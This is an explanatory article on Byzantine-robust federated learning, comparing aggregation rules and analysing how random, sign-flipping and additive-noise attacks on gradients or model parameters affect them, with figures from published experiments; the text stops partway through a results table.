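# Random, inverse and additive-noise attacks as tests of Byzantine-robust learning

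## What is Byzantine-robust learning, and what does an attack test?

Byzantine-robust learning is the study of how to train one model on many computers when some of them may send wrong values. In distributed learning, each computer, or participant, uses its share of the data to work out how the shared model should change. It sends the result to a server or to the other participants, which combine the results they receive. In federated learning, a variant of this, the participants are typically phones or separate institutions, and the data stay where they are. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network asynchrony, biases in local datasets and attackers who want to compromise the system as causes of wrong values.

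The term "Byzantine" comes from the Byzantine generals problem, a 1982 puzzle in distributed computing by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In the puzzle, commanders must agree on a plan even though some of them may be traitors. A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, through malice or fault. An honest participant follows the training protocol. The letter $n$ stands for the number of participants and $f$ for the number that are Byzantine.

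Most defences replace the aggregation rule, the function that combines the messages, with one whose output a few bad messages cannot easily change. To test such a rule, researchers commonly use simple attacks in which the Byzantine participants send random numbers, the honest message reversed, or the honest message with noise added.

### One round of training

In the usual arrangement a central server runs the training in rounds. At the start of round $t$ it sends the current parameters $x_t$, a vector of $d$ numbers, to everyone. Each honest participant $i$ draws a small batch of its data and computes a gradient $V_i$, the vector that gives, for every parameter, how fast the model's error grows as that parameter increases. A Byzantine participant sends whatever vector it likes. The server applies its aggregation rule $F$ and takes a step downhill:

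$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \ldots, V_n),$$

where the learning rate $\gamma_t$ sets the length of the step. This is the model of Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the same work. They assume that the server itself is reliable. If a participant stays silent, the server fills in the zero vector, so silence counts as a message too. They are generous to the attacker: the Byzantine participants know $F$, know every honest message before they send their own, and can collude. An attacker with that knowledge of the honest messages is an omniscient attacker.

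Participants can also send model updates or full parameters instead of gradients. In federated learning, a participant often takes several training steps on its own data before it reports back. It can then send its update, which is the difference between its locally trained parameters and the model it started the round with, or it can send all the parameters of its local model. *Garfield* (2020), a system for Byzantine-robust training, accepts either gradients or whole models as input to its rules. Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, part of a widely used federated-learning framework, measures distances between parameter vectors.

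If everyone starts the round from the same model $x_t$, aggregating full parameters gives the same new model as aggregating updates and adding the result to $x_t$. This holds because adding one fixed vector to all the messages shifts the output of every rule defined below by exactly that vector. The choice between updates and full parameters matters a great deal for an attack, though, because reversing an update is different from reversing a complete set of weights.

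In the decentralised form, there is no server. Each participant trains its own copy of the model on local data for one or more steps, then sends the full parameters to its neighbours in a network. It applies an aggregation rule to its own model and those it receives, and continues training from the result. Each round, the rule runs once per participant instead of once overall, and on a handful of models rather than all $n$. Its robustness therefore depends on the number of Byzantine participants in each neighbourhood. Even without an attack, neighbours' models differ because participants do not start each round from the same model.

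### Why the mean fails

The default rule is the mean,

$$F(V_1,\ldots,V_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i ,$$

which gives every participant an equal say and, when all are honest, averages out their noise. It is also defenceless. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every linear combination $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with non-zero weights, and the proof takes one line. Let participant $n$ be Byzantine and let $U$ be any vector it would like the server to end up with. It sends

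$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i .$$

Multiply by $\lambda_n$, add the honest terms, and everything cancels except $U$.

Suppose 19 honest participants each report a gradient of 1 for some parameter, and a twentieth wants the average to be $-1$. It sends $20 \times (-1) - 19 = -39$, and the mean of the 20 values is $-1$. The server could prevent this by setting that participant's weight to zero, but it would have to know whom to exclude. The same holds when participants send full parameters, where *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) also states that an attacker needs only one compromised device.

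The proof assumes that the attacker knows the honest messages and can send a large vector, and both assumptions matter for testing. The attacker needs to know the honest messages to hit $U$ exactly, but not to do damage, since any large enough vector will pull the mean away. The attacker does need to be able to send a large vector. A Byzantine message no longer than the honest ones contributes at most $1/n$ of its length to the mean, so even the mean can withstand a weak attack.

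### Rules built to resist

One family of rules works on each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes, for coordinate $k$, the ordinary median of the $n$ reported values:

$$F_k = \operatorname{median}\{V_{1,k}, \ldots, V_{n,k}\}.$$

As long as fewer than half of the values are Byzantine, the median lies between the smallest and the largest honest value, whatever the others are. The trimmed mean discards extremes and averages the rest. For a trimming fraction $\beta$ below one half,

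$$F_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{v \in U_k} v ,$$

where $U_k$ holds what is left at coordinate $k$ after the server has removed the largest and the smallest $\beta n$ values. If $\beta n$ is at least $f$, every surviving value lies within the honest range. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both. A close relative, the "mean around median" of Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, averages the $n-f$ values nearest to the median in each coordinate.

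The second family treats a message as a single point in $d$-dimensional space and looks at distances. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all messages:

$$F = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{v \in \mathbb{R}^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - V_i \rVert .$$

The mean minimises the sum of *squared* distances to the messages, so a message's pull on it grows in proportion to its distance. If the distances are not squared, every message pulls equally hard, and an attacker gains no extra influence by sending a more distant one.

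The medoid has the same objective but must pick one of the messages it received:

$$F = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{v \in \{V_1,\ldots,V_n\}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - V_i \rVert .$$

The medoid takes less computation than the geometric median, but papers disagree about whether it is resilient. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluders can defeat a medoid that uses squared distances. One sends a message very far from the others, which pulls the average of all the messages away from the honest ones, and the other sends exactly that average. The server picks the average because it minimises the sum of squared distances. Xie and colleagues cite this result and list the medoid as not resilient, but their definition, given above, uses plain distances, for which the argument fails. By the triangle inequality, if all honest messages lie within a distance $r$ of the true gradient, the plain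 medoid lies within $r(3n-2f)/(n-2f)$ of it. The names also conflict. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) calls the medoid "GeoMed", which is Xie and colleagues' abbreviation for the true geometric median, and counts it as resilient. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) also calls the medoid "GeoMed", but describes it as not formally proven. Readers comparing results for "GeoMed" therefore have to check which rule the experimenters ran.

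Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, repairs the medoid by ignoring remote messages altogether. Each message gets a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest fellow messages (the set $N_i$), and the server outputs the message with the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2, \qquad F = V_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_i s(i).$$

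Krum selects the message whose nearest neighbours are closest to it. When $2f+2<n$, a Byzantine message's neighbours cannot all be Byzantine, because each of the $f$ colluders has only $f-1$ fellow colluders and Krum counts more neighbours than that. A Byzantine message can therefore be selected only if it has honest messages close by and its total score is no worse than an honest message's.

Krum throws away all messages but one, which wastes honest work. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ messages with the lowest scores, a set $S_m$:

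$$F = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in S_m} V_i .$$

The original proposal was slower because it ran Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, and then averaged the $m$ winners. Blanchard and colleagues left the one-pass version above as an open problem. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues reported a proof for any $m$ up to $n-f-2$ in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019). In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues present theirs as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but this seems right only for the newer measure of robustness they use.

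Bulyan combines the two families. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* introduced it because distance is a blunt instrument in high dimension. Two messages that differ by 1 in each of a million coordinates are 1,000 apart, so a Byzantine message can concentrate an error of 1,000 in a single coordinate and look no more remote than that. Bulyan first runs a rule such as Krum over and over, setting the winner aside each time, until it has selected $n-2f$ messages. Then, for each coordinate $k$, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to that median, the set $M_k$:

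$$F_k = \frac{1}{n-4f} \sum_{v \in M_k} v .$$

The first step removes messages that, taken as a whole, are far from the others, and the second removes individual coordinates that are outliers. This requires a stricter condition, $n \ge 4f+3$.

### A guarantee against every attack

What would it mean to say that one of these rules works? Blanchard and colleagues gave the definition on which much of the later literature builds, $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilience. Let the honest messages be independent draws from one distribution $G$ whose mean is the true gradient $g$. Let $B_1, \ldots, B_f$ be *any* random vectors, which may depend on the honest messages, and let them take any $f$ of the $n$ places. For an angle $0 \le \alpha < \pi/2$, the rule $F$ is $(\alpha, f)$-resilient if its output satisfies

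$$\text{(i)}\quad \langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \;>\; 0,$$

and (ii) for $r = 2, 3, 4$, a linear combination of products $\mathbb{E}\lVert G\rVert^{r_1} \cdots \mathbb{E}\lVert G\rVert^{r_{n-f}}$ with $r_1 + \cdots + r_{n-f} = r$ bounds $\mathbb{E}\lVert F\rVert^r$ from above.

Condition (i) requires the average output to have a component along the true gradient of at least $1-\sin\alpha$ times that gradient's length, so that the step goes downhill on average. Condition (ii) keeps the output from varying much more than honest gradients do. Blanchard and colleagues use these conditions, along with standard assumptions about the error function and the learning rate, to prove that training settles where the gradient is close to zero. The strict inequality in (i) also rules out a degenerate solution that Yin and colleagues mention, in which the server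 resists every attack by always outputting zero and so never learns.

The definition covers any messages the Byzantine participants might send, including random vectors, reversed vectors, vectors computed from everything the honest participants sent, and those from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. An experimenter tests one recipe for these messages, on one dataset, with one network and one choice of $n$ and $f$, and measures the final accuracy. If training collapses, the rule is not robust in that setting, but if training succeeds, the experimenter learns only that this recipe failed, and another may succeed. Experiments therefore cannot establish robustness, even if the same attack is repeated on ten more datasets. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the medoid, which they considered non-resilient, survived a random-number attack, and they attributed this to the weakness of the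 attack.

Refutation needs some care as well. The theorems have preconditions, and a rule that collapses in an experiment which violates them has not contradicted its theorem. Krum's proof requires $2f+2<n$ and also

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert ,$$

where $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance (root mean square) between an honest gradient and the true one, and $\eta$ is a factor that grows with $n$ and $f$. The honest messages have to agree well enough for a lie to stand out. Larger batches help, since the noise falls with the square root of the batch size. But close to a minimum $g$ shrinks to nothing while the noise generally does not, and there, as Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge, Byzantine participants can hide inside the honest disagreement.

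Nor does meeting the definition mean that the attacker has achieved nothing. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* makes this its main complaint: a provably convergent rule can converge to a bad model, because a high-dimensional error surface has many flat places and the attacker may have some influence over which one training reaches. Some loss is unavoidable in any case. Yin and colleagues show that, for strongly convex problems with $N$ data points per participant, no algorithm can push the error below the order of

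$$\frac{f/n}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of having Byzantine participants at all.

The currently accepted successor to $(\alpha,f)$-resilience, according to Bareilles and colleagues, makes the amount of damage explicit. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every possible set of $n$ messages and every subset $S$ of $n-f$ of them that might be the honest ones,

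$$\lVert F - \bar V_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert V_i - \bar V_S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar V_S$ is the average over $S$. The output may miss the honest average by at most $\kappa$ times the honest messages' own spread. This too is a statement about the worst case, so the gap between a proof and a passed test remains.

### Twenty participants, six of them Byzantine

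The running example, with $n = 20$ and $f = 6$, comes from the experiments of Xie and colleagues. They trained two image classifiers. The smaller is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and about 118,000 parameters, which they trained to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST in 500 rounds with batches of 32 images. The larger is a convolutional network, which they trained for 4,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They averaged the results of each experiment over ten runs.

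The last column gives the largest $f$ that each rule's condition allows when $n = 20$. For the medoid, this value comes from the triangle-inequality bound.

| Rule | What the server does with 20 messages when $f = 6$ | Largest $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | averages all 20 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | takes the midpoint of the 10th and 11th values | 9 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 0.3$ | drops the 6 highest and 6 lowest values, averages 8 | 6 (9 with $\beta = 0.45$) |
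| Geometric median | finds the point with the least total distance to all 20 | 9 |
| Medoid, plain distances | picks the message with the least total distance to the others | 9 |
| Krum | scores each message on its 12 nearest, outputs one | 8 |
| Multi-Krum | averages up to 12 of the lowest-scoring messages | 8 |
| Bulyan | cannot run: it would have to average $20 - 24 = -4$ values | 4 |

The condition on $f$ is easier to meet than the one on gradient noise. With 20 workers, 6 of them Byzantine, Krum's formula gives $\eta \approx 14.4$, so the proof covers only rounds where the true gradient is more than 14 times as long as the typical error of an honest one. The corresponding factors in Xie and colleagues' theorems are about 13.1 for the geometric median and 3.7 for the coordinate-wise median. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may well work far outside them. But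 gradients from batches of 32 images are noisy, so probably little of the training meets a requirement like Krum's.

The newer measure needs no such assumption about noise. With $n = 20$ and $f = 6$, no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f) = 0.75$. Bareilles and colleagues' bounds put the best possible $\kappa$ between 1.8 and 10.2 for Krum, and between 3 and 7.8 for Multi-Krum with $m = 14$. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which rule is safer in the worst case.

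## What exactly do the three attacks send?

One formula covers all three attacks. Let $V_i$ be the message that Byzantine participant $i$ would send if it followed the protocol, and let $B_i$ be the message it sends instead:

$$B_i = a\,V_i + Z_i .$$

Here $a$ is a number and $Z_i$ is a vector of $d$ random numbers, which the attacker usually draws afresh each round. An honest participant has $a = 1$ and $Z_i = 0$. The attacks change one or both:

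- The random-replacement attack sets $a = 0$ and sends $B_i = Z_i$. In the usual version each entry of $Z_i$ is an independent draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- The inverse attack sets $a = -c$ for some positive $c$, adds no noise, and sends $B_i = -c\,V_i$.
- The additive-noise attack keeps $a = 1$ and sends $B_i = V_i + Z_i$, where the entries of $Z_i$ have standard deviation $\sigma$ and a mean $\mu$ that need not be zero.

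The three attacks differ in what determines the length of the message. A vector of $d$ random entries with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, whatever the honest participants send. In the smaller network of the running example, which has about 118,000 parameters, a standard deviation of 200 gives a length of roughly 69,000. A reversed gradient is $c$ times as long as the honest one, so it shrinks when honest gradients shrink. Added noise does not shrink with them, and it can be large overall even when it is small in each coordinate. In the same network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of about 34.

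### What the attacker has to know

To send random numbers, a participant needs to know only how many parameters the model has, so it can attack without data or training. For the inverse and additive-noise attacks, it must first compute its honest message, as every other participant does, and then alter it. None of the three attacks requires information about other participants. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020), which proposes a defence that scores participants using a small clean dataset, calls such attacks "local" and counts hardware faults that accidentally flip a gradient's sign among them.

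The omniscient version of the inverse attack needs much more. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, every Byzantine participant sends

$$B_i = -c \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} V_j , \qquad c = 10^{20},$$

which is the reversed sum of all the honest gradients. When participants report to a central server, an attacker would have to tap the connections or break into the server to compute this. Xie and colleagues themselves consider the attack hard to carry out in reality. It is easier in decentralised learning, where participants receive their neighbours' full parameters as part of the protocol. A Byzantine participant that waits until its neighbours have sent their models knows all the models it has received before it sends its own.

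Knowing the honest gradients helps an attacker less when all participants draw their data from the same distribution than when their data is heterogeneous. With a shared distribution, every honest gradient has the true gradient $g$ as its mean, so $-V_i$ already points towards $-g$ on average. Reversing the sum of 14 honest gradients gives a more accurate direction, because summing reduces the noise relative to the signal by a factor of $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$. But six colluders can get a factor of $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ by pooling their own gradients, without seeing any honest messages. With heterogeneous data, a participant's own gradient reflects its own data, and its reverse may not oppose the honest average at all.

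The name "omniscient" therefore overstates how much the attack's effect depends on knowing the other participants' gradients. Xie and colleagues compared this attack with random replacement, but the two differ in direction and knowledge, and enormously in size. A participant that multiplied its own gradient by $-10^{20}$, knowing nothing about the others, would wreck the mean just as badly. Omniscient attackers do, however, all send the same vector, whereas participants that reverse their own gradients send vectors that differ as much as honest ones do. This matters for rules such as Krum that select messages with close neighbours.

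### Where the attacks came from

Blanchard and colleagues had already used the reversed sum to prove that one participant can control the mean. In their proof, it cancels the honest messages and leaves only the attacker's target. The omniscient attack of Xie and colleagues drops the target and multiplies the reversed sum by a huge constant, so that it overwhelms the honest messages instead of cancelling them.

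Regatti and colleagues credit the random-replacement attack to *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. Xie and colleagues used it in 2018 under the name "Gaussian attack" and counted it among the weaker attacks. Dong, Cheng and colleagues use the name "reverse attack" for reversing one's own gradient in their 2019 overview, *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries*, where two of ten participants multiply their gradients by $-100$. Regatti and colleagues treat "reverse" and "sign flipping" as two names for the same attack.

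The 2021 survey *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Shi, Wan and colleagues, divides attacks on the parameters into "random modification", such as drawing them from a Gaussian distribution, and "nonrandom modification", such as flipping their signs or enlarging them. Either kind can be applied to gradients or to models. The survey uses "adding noise" for an attack on the training data, in which the participant contaminates its dataset and then trains as usual, rather than for adding noise to the finished message.

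Work on decentralised learning applied the same attacks to full parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2023) tested random replacement and sign-flipping on a network of 100 participants, 20 of them Byzantine. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, 2024; accepted by *IEEE Access* in 2025) used sign-flipping and additive noise, with 2 Byzantine participants out of 20, and called its chosen attacks the most popular poisoning attacks in the literature.

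Other papers from 2025 still use these attacks. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested *FedGuard*, a defence that checks each participant's model on a small public dataset, against seven simultaneous attacks, including all three described here, with up to 90% of participants Byzantine. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) tested their method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* against an "inverse gradient attack" with 200 participants, up to 40% of them malicious.

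### One name, several attacks

The same attack name can refer to different settings, so the table lists the settings in these papers on a common scale. Its last column gives the mean of 20 messages if 6 participants use that setting and nothing limits the size of their messages. "Honest mean" is the average of the honest messages, and the noise figures are standard deviations per coordinate.

| Paper | Its name for the attack | Object attacked | What the participant sends | Mean of 20 messages, 6 Byzantine |
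|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Gaussian | gradient | normal entries, mean 0, standard deviation 200 | 0.7 × honest mean, plus noise of 24.5 |
| Regatti and colleagues | Gaussian | gradient | normal entries, mean 0, "covariance 200" | 0.7 × honest mean, plus noise of 1.7 |
| Dong and colleagues | Gaussian | gradient | normal entries, mean 0, with a variance that is itself random | 0.7 × honest mean, plus noise of varying size |
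| Peng and colleagues | Gaussian | full parameters | normal entries, mean 0, standard deviation 100 | 0.7 × honest mean, plus noise of 12.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | random parameters | full parameters | uniform entries between −1 and 1 | 0.7 × honest mean, plus noise of 0.07 |
| Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues | sign-flipping | full parameters | own message × −1 | 0.4 × honest mean |
| Regatti and colleagues | random sign flip | gradient | own message × a random number, mean about −2, variance 1 | about 0.1 × honest mean |
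| Peng and colleagues | sign-flipping | full parameters | own message × −4 | −0.5 × honest mean |
| Dong and colleagues | reverse | gradient | own message × −100 | −29.3 × honest mean |
| Xie and colleagues | omniscient | gradient | sum of honest messages × −10²⁰ | −4.2 × 10²⁰ × honest mean |
| Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues | noise | full parameters | own message plus noise, mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.1 | honest mean, plus a shift of 0.03 and noise of 0.012 |

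Some of the differences probably come from loose wording. Regatti and colleagues describe a Gaussian attack with a covariance of 200, which means a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. That makes it 14 times weaker than the attack with a standard deviation of 200. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues write $\sigma = 0.1$ but also give 0.1 as the variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.32. Dong and colleagues draw the variance of their random entries from another Gaussian distribution, whose own variance is 100. That recipe is incomplete as written, because the draw could give a negative variance, which is impossible.

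Noise with a mean of 0.1 also shifts every parameter upwards on average. All the Byzantine participants shift the parameters in the same direction, so averaging over more of them removes the random part of the noise but not the shift.

The label "Lie" causes a different confusion, because papers use it for two kinds of attack. It comes from the attack A Little Is Enough, in which the attacker measures the mean and spread of the honest messages in each coordinate and stays within that spread. This attack is calibrated, meaning that its size depends on the statistics of the honest messages. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues use the name in this sense. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the "Lie attack" adds small Gaussian noise to the participant's own parameters, with an "amplification factor" of 1, which makes it an additive-noise attack. A reader who sees that a defence survived "Lie" therefore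 has to check which attack the paper used.

The multiplier $-10^{20}$ also has two uses. Xie and colleagues tested it in the omniscient attack and in one they call "gambler", in which the attacker corrupts single numbers instead of whole messages. They spread the parameters evenly over 20 servers, and on one of these the attacker multiplies each incoming number by $-10^{20}$ with a probability of 0.05%. For the smaller network, this corrupts about 59 numbers per round, and about 95% of the messages contain at least one of them. The gambler attack therefore violates the assumption that $n-f$ messages are intact, which the omniscient attack respects.

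Multipliers this large can also cause numerical overflow. The common 32-bit floating-point format holds numbers only up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If the honest gradients sum to a vector longer than about 0.18, the squared length of the omniscient message exceeds that limit, and a rule that computes squared distances in this format gets infinity. The outcome then depends partly on how the software handles infinities.

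Regatti and colleagues avoided such values by rescaling every message, honest or not, to a fixed length before combining them. Processing by the server before aggregation changes the attack, so a description of an attack is incomplete without it. After rescaling, a vector of random entries has a random direction and the same length as an honest gradient, whether the entries had a standard deviation of 14 or 200. Only the sign of the random multiplier survives, and a normal variable with mean $-2$ and variance 1 is negative about 98% of the time. Clipping, which shortens only messages above a length limit, has a similar effect. Parsa and colleagues assume in their robustness proof that no Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest honest one, and they propose to enforce this by clipping. If the limit is just above the usual honest length, clipping turns a multiplier of $-100$ into one close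 to $-1$.

### Gradients, updates and full parameters

The table mixes attacks on gradients with attacks on full parameters, and for the inverse attack this matters as much as the multiplier. Let $x_t$ be the model at the start of the round and $\Delta_i$ the update that participant $i$ computes from its data. Its full parameters are then $x_t + \Delta_i$. To compare the two cases, subtract $x_t$ from whatever full parameters a Byzantine participant sends, which gives the update that its message amounts to:

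| Attack | Applied to the update | Applied to the full parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | $Z_i$ | $Z_i - x_t$ |
| Inverse | $-c\,\Delta_i$ | $-(1+c)\,x_t - c\,\Delta_i$ |
| Additive noise | $\Delta_i + Z_i$ | $\Delta_i + Z_i$ |

Take the running example, with $c = 1$ and the mean as the aggregation rule, and suppose that all 20 participants compute nearly the same update $\Delta$. If six of them reverse their updates, the new model is

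$$x_t + \frac{14\Delta - 6\Delta}{20} = x_t + 0.4\,\Delta .$$

Training still moves in the right direction, at 40% of its normal speed. Reversing a gradient has the same effect, since a gradient determines a single step. The server could make up for the lost speed by multiplying the learning rate by 2.5, but this would also amplify the noise in the average.

If the six reverse their full parameters instead, the new model is

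$$\frac{14\,(x_t + \Delta) - 6\,(x_t + \Delta)}{20} = 0.4\,(x_t + \Delta) .$$

Every weight shrinks to about 0.4 of its value in one round, including everything the model learned in earlier rounds. Local training in the next round can repair some of the damage, but averaging then shrinks the model again. If each round of local training added the same $\Delta$, the model would settle at $\tfrac{2}{3}\Delta$, which is less than a model that isn't attacked gains in a single round.

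A single round of shrinking may not show up in the accuracy. Suppose a network has no bias terms and its hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all its weights by 0.4 multiplies its outputs by 0.4 once for each layer of weights. A network with two hidden layers has three layers of weights, so its outputs fall to $0.4^3 = 0.064$ of their former size. Their order does not change, so the predicted class stays the same, but the network becomes far less confident. Real networks usually have bias terms, so these proportions do not hold exactly.

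For other multipliers, the same calculation gives the mean as a multiple of the honest mean:

$$1 - (1+c)\,\frac{f}{n} .$$

The sign changes at $c = (n-f)/f$, which is about 2.33 in the running example. Below that value the attack slows training or shrinks the model, and above it the attack reverses the step or the weights. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues give the same threshold for an omniscient attack that sends a negative multiple of the honest average.

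With 20 Byzantine participants out of 100, the formula gives a threshold of $80/20 = 4$, which is the size of the multiplier $-4$ that Peng and colleagues used, whether or not they intended it. The 20 reversed models therefore cancel the 80 honest ones, and the mean of all 100 is close to zero. Their model is a softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, and with all its weights at zero it assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. The cancellation is approximate because each participant in their network averages only over its neighbours, about half of the others. If the participants had sent updates instead of models, the same multiplier would have kept the average model from changing.

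The share of Byzantine participants also varies between neighbourhoods. In the experiments of Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues, two of the 20 participants are Byzantine. When they reverse their full parameters, the mean of all 20 models is 20% smaller than it would be without the attack. But each participant has eight neighbours, and when both Byzantine participants are among them, the mean of those eight models is 50% smaller.

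The two columns of the table agree for additive noise of a fixed size. They differ if the experimenter scales the noise to the message or to the global parameters, because one round usually changes a weight by only a small fraction of its value. Suppose a weight is 0.05 and the honest update changes it by 0.001. Then "10% noise" has a standard deviation of 0.005, five times the update, if it is scaled to the weight, but only 0.0001, a tenth of the update, if it is scaled to the update.

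Papers do not always make clear whether an attack changes the model or the update. In *FedGuard*, Jiang and colleagues write that Byzantine participants in a sign-flipping attack "invert each parameter of their local model updates". This reads like an attack on updates, but the server runs each uploaded model on the public dataset, and the paper uses "model" and "update" almost interchangeably for what participants upload. Anyone repeating the experiment has to check the code to find out whether participants send $-\Delta_i$ or $-(x_t + \Delta_i)$.

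## What does replacing a message with random numbers reveal?

A vector of random numbers is very long and points in no particular direction. Both properties affect how well an aggregation rule withstands the random-replacement attack. A model with 80,000 parameters gives round numbers and is somewhat smaller than the MNIST network in the running example. As before, six of the 20 participants are Byzantine, and they send vectors whose entries are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 200.

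### Where the random vectors lie

Each random vector has a length of about $200\sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 56{,}600$. The length varies by only about 140 from one vector to the next, because the chance deviations nearly cancel across so many entries.

The distance between two of these vectors follows from

$$\lVert Z_i - Z_j \rVert^2 = \lVert Z_i \rVert^2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert^2 - 2\langle Z_i, Z_j\rangle .$$

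The inner product at the end is a sum of 80,000 products that are negative as often as positive. Its size is typically about 0.35% of the squared length, so the two vectors are almost perpendicular. The distance between them is about $\sqrt{2} \times 56{,}600 \approx 80{,}000$.

Honest gradients are tiny compared with the random vectors, so they all lie near the origin, about 56,600 away from each random vector. A random vector is therefore closer to every honest message than to any other random vector, so the six Byzantine participants cannot form a cluster the way the honest ones do.

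### Why Krum and the medoid choose an honest message

Suppose that any two honest gradients lie about 5 apart. The exact figure hardly matters. Krum and the medoid then compare these totals:

| Quantity the rule minimises | Honest message | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Krum: squared distances to the 12 nearest | 300 | 38 billion |
| Medoid: plain distances to all others | 339,000 | 1.19 million |
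| Medoid: squared distances to all others | 19 billion | 77 billion |

An honest message has 13 honest neighbours, enough for Krum to compute its score without including any random vectors. The medoid does include them, but they add nearly the same amount to every honest message's total. Either version of the medoid selects an honest message, because an honest message has six distant neighbours and a random vector has 19.

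The gap between honest and random scores is so wide that the attack cannot expose some configuration errors. If the server wrongly sets $f = 0$, Krum counts 18 neighbours instead of 12. Honest scores rise to 16 billion and random ones to about 70 billion, so the server still picks an honest message. The attack can expose a Multi-Krum setting that averages too many messages, since averaging 15 of the 20 includes at least one random vector.

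### Why the medians barely move

In each coordinate, the honest values lie close together near zero, and a random value almost always falls outside their range, above or below with equal probability. The coordinate-wise median is the midpoint of the 10th and 11th of the 20 values, six of which are random. In 31% of coordinates, three random values fall on each side, so the output is the midpoint of the 7th and 8th honest values, which is the honest median. In another 47%, the split is four to two, which moves the output by one place in the honest ranking. All six random values fall on the same side in only 3% of coordinates, which moves the output by three places.

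These displacements go up as often as down, so over the whole vector they add noise with no consistent direction. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the standard deviation of the output rises from about $0.33s$ to about $0.40s$. The trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.3$ removes six values at each end, so it discards every random value even when all six fall on one side.

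The geometric median benefits similarly from the random directions. All messages pull on it equally hard, so six pulls in the same direction would add up to 6, but six perpendicular pulls add up to only $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$. If each honest message lies a distance $r$ from the honest centre, the random vectors shift the geometric median by about $0.18r$, compared with about $0.47r$ for six distant vectors in one common direction.

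The mean has no such protection, because averaging leaves noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6} \times 200/20 \approx 24.5$ in every coordinate. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Xie and colleagues used for MNIST, this noise randomly moves every weight by about 2.4 each round, which is many times the size of a typical weight.

### What the experiments found

The 2018 experiment by Xie and colleagues fits this geometry. On MNIST, the mean failed and all the other rules stayed close together. The geometric median and "mean around median" learned as if there were no attack. Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median converged slightly more slowly, and Krum and the medoid were slowest. But Krum and the medoid were also slowest when all 20 participants were honest, so most of their lag probably comes from keeping only one message per round.

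The most informative result is that the medoid succeeded, although it was supposedly not resilient. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of the attack. The CIFAR-10 results were similar. In *Phocas*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) ran the same test on the trimmed mean and on their new rule, Phocas, which averages the values nearest to the trimmed mean. Again the mean failed, and the other rules performed almost identically.

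Newer experiments give the same picture, with one instructive exception. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, proposes a rule that gives less weight to updates far from the coordinate-wise median. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data and ten participants, three of whom sent large Gaussian noise. These are the accuracies after 25 rounds, averaged over five runs:

| Rule | Accuracy under random replacement |
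|---|---|
| Mean | 9.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 9.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 72.6% |
| Geometric median | 72.6% |
| FedTether, fixed version | 72.4% |

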